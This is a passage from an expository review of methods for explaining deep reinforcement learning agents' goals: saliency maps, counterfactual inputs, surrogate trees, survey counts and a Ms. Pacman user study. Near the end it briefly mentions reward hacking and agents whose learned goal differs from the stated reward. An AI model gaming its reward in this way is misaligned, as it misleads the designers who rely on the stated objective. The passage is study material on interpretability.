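Such a policy is easier to explain in one respect, since anyone with access to the input can read the current goal. They can also change the goal while keeping the camera image the same and see what the robot does. If the robot takes the same action for every goal, the goal doesn't explain why it took that action rather than another.

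### Three hard cases

A thermostat turns on the heating when the room is colder than the setting on its dial. It has no reward function and no training, so strictly it has none of the four kinds of objective, although the dial works much like a preset one. If the residents move out, the thermostat keeps heating the empty rooms. If someone disconnects the boiler, it keeps signalling for heat. It therefore fails both tests that psychologists used on rats, even though turning the dial changes its behaviour at once. This shows that an adjustable goal that anyone can read is not enough to make a system goal-directed. The explanation for why the heating is on is also very short: the room is at 18 degrees and the dial is at 20. A programmable thermostat that lowers its own setting at night has a simple derived objective, and its schedule becomes part of the explanation.

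A chess program's preset objective is to win. Dazeley and colleagues give "why didn't you wish to play the rook to c7?" as an example of a question that calls for a disposition explanation. Someone who asks this already knows the preset objective and is probably looking for a subgoal, such as keeping the rook back to guard the king. A program that searches ahead has something like a subgoal in the line of play it currently ranks highest. A network that picks moves without searching may have no such line, so saying that it was guarding its king would be a claim about its acquired goal.

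Chess programs can also be goal-directed in one position and habitual in another. Daw and colleagues note that reinforcement learning systems commonly search part of the way and use stored values for the rest. Suppose a programmer reverses the rules so that the player who is checkmated wins, and updates the score for checkmate but not the stored values. When a checkmate is close enough for the search to find, the program will immediately try to get itself mated. Earlier in the game, it will still protect its king, because the search stops before reaching checkmate and the stored values reflect the old rules. Similarly, the rats' action closest to the food seemed to stay sensitive to the food's value for longest. People also appear to mix the two systems, and *Goals and Habits in the Brain* cites a finding that they differ in how much they rely on each.

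The last case is an agent whose reward changes halfway through training. Suppose the designer gives the original delivery robot sturdier wheels and removes the 8-point penalty for slipping. The new reward function is still a preset objective, because the designer, not the robot, chose it. But the policy still reflects the old reward function for a time, so the preset objective and the acquired goal differ.

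How long this lasts depends on which route the change affects. The mail robot would correct its mistake after two trips because it kept using the route that had become worse. Here, the robot avoids the route that has improved. The short route is now worth 7, but the robot's estimate is still 3, so it will keep taking the long route for 4 points unless random exploration sends it across the wet floor a few times. In the grid experiment, all the agents, including those that had failed the test, recovered once Wan and colleagues let them train on the whole grid again. Until the robot gets similar experience, its current reward function can't explain why it avoids the spill, and the explanation has to mention a penalty that no longer exists.

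## Methods that explain what the agent perceives

Most methods for explaining deep agents produce explanations that contain no reference to rewards. The main ones are saliency maps, counterfactual inputs and surrogate models. A surrogate model imitates the network in a form that people can read, such as a decision tree.

| Method | Question it answers | What it needs from the agent |
|---|---|---|
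| Perturbation saliency | Blurring or removing which parts of the input changes the output? | Its outputs for altered inputs |
| Gradient saliency | Which pixels would affect the output most if they changed very slightly? | Its weights, and a network that is differentiable throughout |
| SARFA | Which parts of the input favour this action over the others? | A Q-value for every action |
| Counterfactual input | What small change to the input would lead to another action? | Its actions for altered inputs, and for some methods its inner layers |
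| Surrogate decision tree | Which rules roughly reproduce the agent's choices? | Its actions in many states, and preferably its Q-values |

### Perturbation and gradient saliency

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small patch of a game screen at a time and measured how much the network's output changed. Their agents' networks had two kinds of output: a score for each action, and an estimate $V$ of the return from the present state. For a patch centred on pixel $(i,j)$ of an image $I$, the altered image is

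$$I' = I \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + A \odot M_{ij}$$

where $A$ is a blurred copy of the whole image and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask $M_{ij}$ is highest at the chosen pixel and fades towards 0 around it, so $I'$ is the original screen with one soft smudge. The patch then gets two saliency scores, one for the policy and one for the value:

$$S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2, \qquad S_V(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(V(I) - V(I')\bigr)^2$$

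Here $\pi_u$ is the list of action scores before the network converts them to probabilities. Repeating the calculation for every fifth pixel in each direction gives a complete map. Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur because a plain grey square would add edges and colours that the network might react to. Blurring the ball in Pong, for example, only makes its position less certain.

Suppose that blurring the spill makes the delivery robot's network treat the floor as dry. The value at the junction is the value of the better route, so it rises from 4 to 7, and the spill scores $\frac{1}{2}(4-7)^2 = 4.5$. The spill gets the same score for a robot with a slip penalty of 20, because that robot would also switch from a long route worth 4 to a short route worth 7.

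Suppose a third robot has no slip penalty and earns 3 points for mopping up the spill on its way. The short route is worth 10 to this robot with the spill and 7 without it, so the spill again scores 4.5. The formula squares the difference, so the score doesn't show whether the spill is good or bad for the robot. Watching where the robot drives helps only partly. A robot with a slip penalty of 4 also drives straight onto the spill, and its map also marks the spill, with a score of 2. This robot puts up with the water to save time, but an observer could easily think it was rewarded for mopping.

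Gradient saliency scores each pixel with a derivative instead of a blur. For an output $f$, the score of pixel $x_k$ is the size of $\partial f/\partial x_k$, the rate at which the output changes as that pixel changes. This score is quick to compute and has an exact meaning, but it is based on tiny pixel changes that may not correspond to anything that could happen in the game. Greydanus and colleagues tried the blur because they found gradient maps hard to interpret.

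### Saliency for one chosen action

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, objected that existing perturbation methods mark things that have nothing to do with the action. In one of their chess positions, White moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes every white move worth much less, so the older methods mark it. These methods also mark a black pawn whose removal would only improve a different bishop move.

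Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), removes one feature at a time, such as a chess piece, and asks two things about the effect. The first is whether the removal specifically hurts the chosen action $\hat a$. SARFA converts the Q-values into shares and measures the drop in the share of $\hat a$ between the original state $s$ and the altered state $s'$:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

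If losing the queen lowers every Q-value equally, the shares stay the same and $\Delta p$ is 0. SARFA then checks whether the removal rearranges the *other* actions among themselves. It computes their shares with $\hat a$ left out, and measures how far these shares move with a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$. The final score combines both results:

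$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

This is the harmonic mean of $K$ and $\Delta p$, which is low if either is low. The black pawn gets a low score because removing it mostly changes how the other moves compare with each other.

The delivery robot has only one alternative to turning left at the junction, so the relative weights of the alternatives cannot change and $K = 1$. Turning left has a share of 0.73 with the spill and 0.05 without it, which gives $\Delta p = 0.68$ and a score of 0.81. SARFA also keeps the sign of the change, which the squared formula loses. For the robot with a slip penalty of 4, removing the spill would make driving straight more attractive, so $\Delta p$ is negative and the spill does not count as a reason for going straight. For the cleaning robot, $\Delta p$ is positive but small, because that robot would also go straight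 on a dry floor.

However, SARFA cannot distinguish objectives that lead to the same Q-values. Suppose that slips do no damage, but the robot needs eight extra steps to get up, losing 1 point per step. The short route is still worth $10 - 3 - 0.5 \times 8 = 3$. Any method that uses only Q-values will therefore produce identical maps for this robot, which avoids delay, and the earlier one, which avoids damage.

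Puri and colleagues tested the method by giving 40 chess players 15 puzzles, with or without a saliency map of the solution.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67 seconds |
| Blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, adapted to chess | 40.8% | 71 seconds |
| Change in the chosen move's Q-value alone | 24.6% | 102 seconds |

Players did worse with either of the older kinds of map than with no map. The experiment measured how well a map shows which pieces matter for a good move, which is not quite the same as how well it explains an agent. Stockfish 10, which supplied the moves, searches ahead using a hand-designed evaluation and was not trained by reward. SARFA also tests each feature separately, and because it only removes features, it cannot mark an empty square that makes a move possible.

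### Finding planted hint pixels

To test whether their saliency maps could reveal a bad strategy, Greydanus and colleagues deliberately trained an agent to use one. They encoded a strong "expert" agent's most probable action as a row of bright pixels at the top of each game frame, then trained a network to predict the expert's actions from these frames. This network could read the answer from the pixels. A control network learned the same task with random hint pixels, so it had to use the game itself. Both networks played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly showed the difference in all three games tested.

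The researchers then showed 31 students videos of the two agents playing Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The students watched the plain videos first and then the same videos with saliency maps. Each time, they said which agent had the more robust strategy.

| | Can't tell | Agent that reads the hints | Control agent (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
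| Video only | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| Video with saliency map | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

Before seeing the maps, 67.7% of the students thought the first agent relied mainly on the ball. After seeing them, the same percentage named the hint pixels.

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18 out of 31 after the students saw the maps. Every student saw the maps second, and no comparison group watched the plain videos twice, so some of the gain may come from a second look. Both agents had learned the same task, by imitation rather than from reward. The students' answers were about what information each agent used, and the maps would have taught them nothing about what goal either agent was pursuing.

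Greydanus and colleagues also used their maps on agents that played badly. Their partly trained Ms. Pacman agents followed the corridors and ignored the ghosts. This led the researchers to read the reward function, where they noticed that being caught by a ghost carried no direct penalty, which the maps alone had not shown.

### Testing claims drawn from saliency maps

In the hint-pixel experiment, the researchers knew the right answer in advance. Usually nobody does, so people speculate. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Forty proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were barely testable, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

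Atrey and colleagues proposed stating such claims in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. They could then use a claim to predict how the saliency map should change when they changed the game. To make these changes they used Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. Moving an object produces a screen that could occur in a game, unlike blurring part of the image. They tested three claims, each with three kinds of saliency map.

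Good Breakout players dig a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces around behind them. Saliency maps were bright around a tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them, but an experiment cast doubt on this. If the agent had learned to do so, the tunnel should have stayed bright when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. Instead, it dimmed when they moved the bricks left and brightened when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle across as well did not restore the pattern.

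*The agent uses the score as a guide.* In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency map often highlighted the displayed score as brightly as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it from time to time or replaced it with random numbers. These changes hurt the agent's performance to different degrees, but the score's saliency stayed close to its original pattern. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. The map correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but not which changes to the score would hurt its performance.

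Researchers tested the hypothesis that an agent playing Amidar watches nearby enemies, because enemies seemed to light up in its saliency maps as they approached. Over 1,000 frames, they found no substantial correlation between an enemy's distance and its brightness, and moving enemies closer had almost no effect on their brightness.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot support an explanation without other evidence. Their experiments covered two games and one training algorithm. The tunnel result also does not rule out that the agent aimed at some tunnels, since a network can learn a trick for the right-hand side of the screen without learning it for the left. The maps did measure how sensitive the output was to each patch, but the inference from that measurement to a concept such as "tunnel" or "danger" failed.

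### Saliency combined with experiments

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, responded to this criticism by turning the maps into numbers and testing them against behaviour. They added up the saliency of each pixel in an object, such as the ball, and averaged the totals over 50 screens. They used the same screens throughout training, so any change in the averages came from the network's weights. This addresses the common worry that saliency maps mark edges and bright colours whatever the network has learned.

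In Breakout, agents trained with two variants of Q-learning ended up with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with two algorithms that learn a policy directly. When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, the Q-learning agents lost almost all of their score at some stages of training, while the others played as before. Changing the colour of the wall or the score display, which received little saliency, had no measurable effect on any agent. A prediction drawn from saliency therefore passed the kind of test that Atrey and colleagues had asked for.

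In another experiment, more directly related to the agent's objective, they built two-ball versions of Pong with identical graphics but different rewards. The second ball was worthless in one version and earned the agent points in the other. Agents concentrated on the first ball when the second was worthless, and on the second when hitting it earned points. When an agent could reach only one of the balls, it usually went for the one with more saliency. A change of reward can therefore show up clearly in a saliency map.

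Working backwards from the map to the reward is much harder. The agents in the first version still gave some saliency to the worthless ball and sometimes chased it, so a ball marked on the map was not necessarily rewarded. Beylier and colleagues could recognise this as an unintended strategy because they had written the reward functions.

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that saliency maps for agents still lack a known truth to check against. They note that Greydanus and colleagues verified a map only where they had planted the feature. Their remedy is an exact copy of the Atari 2600 console that lets gradients pass through it, so researchers can compare an explanation of a pixel with how the console actually produced it. So far they have shown only that this is feasible. The copy gives researchers the console's known mechanism but not a trained agent's,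 so they can use it to expose a bad method but not to confirm a particular agent's map.

### Counterfactual inputs

A saliency map shows where a change would matter, but not what the change would have to be. Counterfactual methods search for that change. Gajcin and Dusparic trace many of them to a formula for classifiers. For an original input $x$ and a desired output $y'$, the search looks for the input $x'$ that minimises

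$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term is small when the model $f$ gives the desired output, the second is small when the two inputs are similar, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. This can fail with images because a change too faint for people to see may alter a network's decision.

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) avoided this in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* by training additional networks to draw the changed screen. They first recorded 25 million steps of the agent's play. An encoder learned to compress each screen while discarding whatever would reveal the agent's action, and a generator learned to redraw the screen from the compressed version and the agent's action probabilities. The generator therefore had to rely on those probabilities for the details connected with the action.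 To explain a decision, the method searches the agent's last inner layer for a nearby point at which the agent would prefer another action, and passes the new probabilities to the generator. In Space Invaders, for example, the redrawn screen might lack one enemy. Unlike blurring, this method requires access to the network's internals.

Olson and colleagues tested the counterfactual pictures on people who were not experts in machine learning. They trained one Space Invaders agent normally and another without showing it the position of its own ship, and both scored about the same. After watching videos, 57% of 30 participants picked out the flawed agent, and 90% did after also seeing the pictures. None identified the specific flaw from the videos, but 60% did after seeing the pictures. Another 30 participants were instead shown real game screens that were similar to the current one but in which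 the agent had acted differently. Their success rate fell from 63% to 47%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The first group's improvement is therefore not explained by having a second try.

However, the generated pictures can be wrong. One from a submarine game showed two submarines, which never happened in the recorded play. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) avoids generating pictures by describing the state as a list of variables, such as a taxi's coordinates and its passenger's location. Its program changes the variables one unit at a time, working outwards from the current state, until the agent's action changes. The result is exact for those variables, and computing it requires only the action the agent chooses in each state. A trained taxi agent's decision to pick up a passenger stayed the same in only 3 connected states, whereas one of its driving decisions stayed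 the same in 125. The search becomes slow when many connected states share the same action, and its results are harder to read if the variables are raw pixels.

If the delivery robot's list included slip risk, this search could roughly locate the thresholds that distinguish the original robot from the one with a slip penalty of 20.

Later work has varied what the counterfactual changes. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) runs a model of the environment backwards to generate an earlier state in which the agent would have done what the user expected. Participants who saw these states were better at finding what in the environment had made the agent fail. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that Gajcin and Dusparic have also defined counterfactuals that keep the state but change the agent's goal, so the explanation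 would directly involve the objective. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that counterfactual methods for these agents have so far been used only in simplified settings such as grids and Atari games.

### Surrogate models

Saliency maps and counterfactual inputs explain one decision at a time. A surrogate model covers the whole policy by imitating it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed a method called VIPER, which turns a network into a decision tree:

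1. The network plays, and the program records each state with the network's action.
2. A standard algorithm fits a decision tree to these records.
3. The tree plays, and the program records the states it reaches, each with the action the network would have taken there.
4. The program adds these to the earlier records, fits a new tree and repeats the process. It finally keeps the best tree.

The third step matters because a tree that makes mistakes ends up in states that the network would never have visited. VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake is expensive, using the gap between the best and the worst action:

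$$\ell(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

At the robot's junction this weight is $4 - 3 = 1$, and with a slip penalty of 20 it is $4 - (-3) = 7$, so the objective affects how VIPER builds the tree. But the finished rule, "if the short corridor is wet, turn left", could be the same for both robots and would contain neither penalty.

Bastani and colleagues used trees mainly because it is much easier to prove things mathematically about trees than about networks. Their checks found a case where one tree lost a simplified version of Pong. They lengthened the paddle slightly to fix this, then proved that the tree never loses. Their tree for the Atari version of Pong used the positions of the ball and paddles as inputs, because people would struggle to understand rules about thousands of separate pixels.

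A tree can also be too large to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone can trace the rules behind one action of a deep VIPER tree, but people can't carry out the tree's calculations themselves. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), the trees that imitate agents in a team each have about 1,800 end points at one depth limit and 4,200 at a larger one.

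Smaller trees may be less faithful. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, compressed a network that controls a power grid into a tree with 100 end points. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, so it would misdescribe more than a fifth of the network's decisions. How much a tree loses also depends on the task. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), a tree scored 488 against its network's 500 at balancing a pole on a cart, but 5,023 against 8,898 at making a simulated two-legged animal run.

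A good score doesn't show that a surrogate is faithful, either. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) describes a tree that outperformed its network in the game Road Runner while agreeing with it only 54.7% of the time. In Ms. Pacman, another surrogate agreed with its network 82.9% of the time but played badly. A surrogate can also match its network closely on individual states but behave differently over time. The tree in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) closely matched its network's choices on recorded states of the pole-balancing task. When it controlled the cart itself, it switched rapidly between pushing left and right, whereas the network applied smooth, gradual forces.

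## Why most methods stop at perception

Saliency maps, counterfactual inputs and surrogate trees show how an agent's input led to its action but leave out its objective. In their paper on levels of explanation, Dazeley and colleagues wrote that most explanations of deep reinforcement learning cover only "the reactive parts of the algorithm", mainly because the agents have preset objectives. They cited three papers to support the word "most". One explains a StarCraft II agent with a causal model, another describes the design of a StarCraft II agent, and the third is about computer vision. A few paragraphs earlier, they had cited the causal model as early work on explaining goals. Three papers are too few to show what most methods do, but later surveys allow a rough count.

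### How common the different methods are

*Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023) reviews 189 studies, most published between 2017 and 2022, and sorts them by how they produce an explanation. The table regroups those categories by what a person learns from the explanation.

| What the explanation conveys | Bekkemoen's categories | Studies | Share of 189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered, or what other input would change the action | Feature importance, generative models | 45 | 24% |
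| Rules that turn inputs into actions | Interpretable agents, agent distillation | 52 | 28% |
| An overview or description of the agent's behaviour | Important states and transitions, state abstraction, agent behaviour, textual justification, tools for inspection | 67 | 35% |
| What the agent will do next, or what will come of its action | Intended behaviour, expected outcome | 22 | 12% |
| The agent's subtasks or a reward function | Task decomposition, reward function | 13 | 7% |

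The counts add up to 199 because some studies belong to more than one category.

Only about a quarter of the studies stop at perception, if "perception" means the agent's input and its effect on the action. Including the studies on readable rules raises the share to about half. The claim that most methods leave out the objective has better support, since at most 35 studies (19%) are in the two groups that deal directly with the future or with what the agent is trying to achieve.

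That 19% is approximate. Two of the five studies about reward functions don't explain what an agent is pursuing. In one, a robot corrects a human teammate's mistaken idea of the task, and the other infers what medical experts value from records of their decisions. However, some descriptions of behaviour do mention a purpose. Bekkemoen quotes a generated sentence in which Pacman moves right "to eat the dot". Such sentences aren't always reliable. One text method learned from explanations written by people, so it gives the reason a person would give, which may not be the agent's.

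Saulières sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action. This division doesn't separate perception from objectives, because a saliency map and a reward decomposition can both explain a single action. The most common way to explain a policy is to make it readable. Of the 88 works that do this, 54 learn a readable policy directly and 34 build a surrogate, most often a decision tree. Nearly all the surrogates are rules or graphs that map states to actions. But 20 of the 54 directly learned policies are hierarchical, with a high-level policy that chooses among subtasks and low-level policies that carry them out. Reading the high-level policy shows which subtask the agent is working on, which is a derived objective. Only 12 of these 20 works focus on making the policy interpretable, while the others aimed at better performance.

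The definition of "reactive" affects the count even more. Dazeley and colleagues also class explanations of outcomes as zero-order, so even a comparison of two routes by expected reward counts as reactive. Under that definition, it is almost guaranteed that most methods are reactive. In their survey, they describe work on perception as both a significant part of the field and limited. Both can be true if most of that work reuses general tools for neural networks and little of it is specific to reinforcement learning.

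### The argument from preset objectives

Across their two papers, Dazeley and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. A typical agent has a single objective, which its designer set in advance.
2. Users already know this objective, can work it out by watching, or can hear it from the developer.
3. Explaining the objective therefore adds little.
4. This is why most methods explain only the agent's reaction to its input.

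The premise about a single objective fits the agents that most researchers study. An Atari agent, for example, usually has one score to increase. But one score can combine several aims. Dazeley and colleagues describe a robot that takes the long way round a room because a vase stands in a narrow part of the direct route. They say that people will understand this only if the robot mentions its secondary objective of not damaging anything. A designer could give this robot separate rewards for speed and for leaving the vase intact, or one reward function with a penalty for breakage. With a suitable penalty, the robot makes the same detour in both cases, and an observer needs the same explanation. The delivery robot similarly has one preset reward function, which trades time against slips.

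Keeping the rewards separate matters if the priorities can change while the robot runs, because then nobody can look up the current trade-off in advance. If the priorities stay fixed, whether there is anything to explain depends on whether the objective involves a trade-off, not on the number of reward functions.

The premise about users is most plausible where it says that developers can simply tell people the objective, since a reward function may take only a few lines to state. But many people encounter an agent without hearing from its developer. Dazeley and colleagues themselves cite a working group on transparency standards that distinguishes users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and the wider public, all of whom may need explanations of an autonomous system.

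They also discuss an accident that shows how much a brief statement of the goal can leave out. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road with a bicycle. According to investigators' preliminary findings, the system detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact and determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was necessary. The car did not brake because emergency braking had been disabled to prevent erratic driving. Someone who knew only that the car was supposed to reach its destination safely could not have guessed this. The setting was an engineering decision, not a learned behaviour, but a reward function can contain a similar compromise between smoothness and safety.

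Users who know an agent's objective may still want to know how it led to a particular action. In their survey, Dazeley and colleagues rightly say that explaining the *choice* of goal is relatively meaningless when there is only one to choose from, but how that goal led to the action is a separate question. They also warn that telling users an action was the fastest or the cheapest explains little, and they recommend comparing the action with an alternative. Such a comparison would show how the objective affected the decision, so by recommending it they accept that there is still something to explain when users know the objective.

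Suppose the bystander at the junction knows the delivery robot's reward function exactly. She looks at the spill and guesses that the risk of slipping is 20%. She then calculates

$$\text{short: } 10 - 3 - 0.2 \times 8 = 5.4, \qquad \text{long: } 10 - 6 = 4$$

and expects the robot to go straight ahead. When it turns left, she is more puzzled than someone who knew nothing about the rewards. What she lacks is the robot's experience that half of all crossings end in a slip, and the reward function doesn't contain that. An explanation would have to tell her that the robot expects to lose 4 points to slipping on the short route, whereas she had estimated 1.6.

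A more serious objection is that the policy may not pursue the stated objective. Bekkemoen notes that understanding a reward function doesn't prevent reward hacking, where an agent earns reward in a way that nobody intended. In that case the reward function still explains the behaviour, but the designer's summary of the function does not. If the policy has instead learned a different goal, like the robot that heads for green doors, a developer could tell users the exact reward function in good faith and still be wrong about the agent's goal.

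### Other reasons for the gap

Even if explaining a preset objective adds little, that might not be why such explanations are rare. If it were the main reason, we would expect researchers to have explained the goals of agents that have several, but not the objectives of agents with only one. The literature doesn't fit either prediction well.

Agents that choose among goals or subgoals were well established by 2021, yet Dazeley and colleagues found no attempts to explain their behaviour by the goal currently selected. That finding was slightly overstated, because Bekkemoen lists a 2018 system that labels each subtask in human language. Still, Bekkemoen's whole category of task decomposition has only eight studies. Meanwhile, researchers were already explaining the rewards of agents whose objective was preset. In one grid world, they split the reward into parts for a cliff, gold, a monster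 and treasure, so that users could see which part made one action better than another.

Classifier methods are easy to run on deep agents, which seems to have shaped the field considerably. Post-hoc feature importance is the largest of Bekkemoen's categories about inputs, and at least 15 of its 25 studies apply tools from supervised learning. Eight of these use or analyse SHAP, a method from game theory that divides a model's output among its input features. The other seven use tools such as class activation maps, which mark the image regions that contributed to an output. One of the eight SHAP studies found that earlier applications of SHAP to reinforcement learning had been incorrect or incomplete. Classifiers also have no objective beyond giving the right answer, so tools designed for them have no way to represent any other objective.

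The availability of these tools explains why researchers began with perception, but it doesn't explain as well why so many kept focusing on it. They may have done so partly because it is difficult to identify a trained agent's objective.

A Q-value is the sum of expected future rewards, so it doesn't show which rewards led the agent to prefer an action. Dazeley and colleagues describe how Cruz and colleagues tried to solve this by converting Q-values into probabilities of success. This is easy if the only reward is 10 points for success and there is no discounting, since a Q-value of 7 then means a 70% chance of success. It would fail for the delivery robot, whose short route has a Q-value of 3 although the robot always arrives. Bekkemoen describes a method by Yau and colleagues that records extra information during training because the Q-values alone are not enough to recover it afterwards.

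If this difficulty matters, explanations of outcomes should be more common where researchers can change the agent before training. Bekkemoen's counts are consistent with this. In 61 studies, researchers modified the agent or its model of the environment before training, and 10 of these (16%) explain expected outcomes, compared with 7 of the 112 post-hoc studies (6%). Feature importance, which needs no record of rewards, is about equally common in both groups (26% and 22%). The numbers are small, and researchers who redesign an agent may simply be more interested in its objective, but the argument from preset objectives gives no reason to expect this difference.

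The way researchers evaluate explanations may also have discouraged work on objectives. An agent's decision, unlike a classifier's output, usually has no correct label to compare it with. According to Towers and colleagues, most researchers who test explanations on people have therefore asked them to predict the agent's next action. This task has a clear right answer, but a method that reveals the agent's objective gets no credit for doing so unless that also improves people's predictions.

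Poor user tests can't be the main reason most methods stop at perception, because most papers don't test their explanations on people at all. Towers and colleagues cite a survey by Milani and colleagues in which only 16 of 74 papers included a user study.

These causes are compatible. Preset objectives probably made the gap easier to overlook, because developers working on a game already knew what the score rewarded. The inherited tools and the lack of information in Q-values better explain why the gap persists for agents with several goals.

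### Can people identify the goal from an explanation?

In their Ms. Pacman experiment, Towers and colleagues asked about the agent's goal instead of its next action, which is what studies usually ask about. The dot-eating, hunting, surviving and dying agents all used the same form of deep Q-learning and trained for 10 million steps.

The researchers selected 20 game screens, five from each agent's play, and generated explanations of what each of the four agents would do on every screen, making 80 combinations of screen and goal. The 100 participants were English-speaking adults in North America and the UK, recruited through a crowdsourcing website. After a short introduction and a comprehension question, each participant answered four questions with each of the four explanation methods, in random order, giving 400 answers per method. Participants also rated their confidence in every answer.

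The videos came from the agents' training, the saliency maps from SARFA, and the summaries of expected rewards from a technique that splits the Q-value by time step.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Answers marked confident or very confident | Correct among those | Participants with at least 3 of 4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 44 |
| Expected-reward summary | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 9 |
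| Next-action sentence | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 8 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 5 |
| Expected from guessing | 25% | | | 5 |

Participants using saliency maps did about as well as they would have by guessing. With four independent guesses, about 68% of people would get at least one answer right and about 5% would get three or more. With saliency maps, 67% got at least one right and 5% got three or more. Over all 16 questions, the best participant got 9 right and the worst got 1.

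#### What people confused with what

The mistakes with saliency maps clustered on particular wrong goals. Participants most often took the dot-eating agent for the one that hunted pills and ghosts, the hunting agent for the one trying to survive, and the surviving agent for the hunter. For the agent trying to die, 37 answers named eating dots, and no other goal got more than 25. People apparently drew conclusions from the maps, but the wrong ones. When a ghost matters to the network, the map looks much the same whether the agent is trying to chase it, avoid it or run into it.

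The videos confused participants in a different way. Participants recognised the hunting agent in 69.3% of cases but the dot-eating agent in only 40.5%. For the dot-eater, they chose the hunting goal 46 times and the correct one 41 times. Towers and colleagues attribute this to overlapping strategies. An agent seeking energy pills also has to travel through corridors full of dots, so a short clip may fit both goals. Even the agent trying to die was hard to recognise, with 45 correct answers, 28 for hunting and 21 for surviving.

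The expected-reward summaries came second largely because of the agent trying to die, the only one with negative rewards. On the other three goals, they averaged about 30%. The agent's goal didn't require the minus sign that revealed it, because the researchers could have given the agent a bonus for losing a life instead of a penalty for each step it survived. With discounting, the agent would still have had a reason to die quickly, but its expected rewards would have been positive.

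The next-action sentences also did well on only one goal, survival, with 46.5% of answers correct. People's expectations probably explain much of this result. Participants chose survival in 144 of their 400 answers with this method, compared with 59 for hunting pills and ghosts, and choosing survival so often would raise their score on that goal even if the sentences didn't help them. On the other three goals, they averaged about 23%, slightly below chance.

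#### Confidence and ratings

Confidence predicted accuracy only with the videos, where accuracy rose from 31% for answers marked "unconfident" to 60% for those marked "very confident". With next-action sentences, only 21% of "very confident" answers were right. People who took longer over these sentences did better, perhaps because they imagined how the action might serve each goal. Across the whole survey, though, the link between time and accuracy was weak.

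After each method, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well the explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal. The next-action sentences were rated 3.50, almost as high as the videos at 3.56, but led to little more than half as many correct answers. The expected-reward summaries had the lowest rating, 3.01, despite coming second in accuracy. A developer who relied on these ratings would choose next-action sentences over reward summaries, which may be another reason why reactive explanations are still used. Towers and colleagues report that two earlier studies of agents with different reward functions also found high confidence but poor performance.

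#### How much the experiment can settle

The results are relevant to the claim that users can work out a preset objective by watching the agent. After seeing a video, participants chose the wrong goal in nearly half of their answers, even though they had a list of the four possible goals, which users outside an experiment would not have. However, Dazeley and colleagues had longer observation in mind, and participants might have learned much more from several complete games than from one clip.

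The experiment supports their argument in another respect, because a one-line description of the reward function, such as "+1 for every dot", would have revealed the answer and beaten all four methods. When people only need to know which preset objective an agent has, telling them is better than any of these explanations.

The study also asked only four questions per method, so a single mistake changed a participant's score considerably. Some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, and the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions. Most of the comparison uses one example of each kind of explanation, so the result for SARFA need not hold for every saliency method. The participants' age, gender, education and knowledge of AI and the game together accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in accuracy, but the study did not specifically test the developers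 who would use these methods for debugging.

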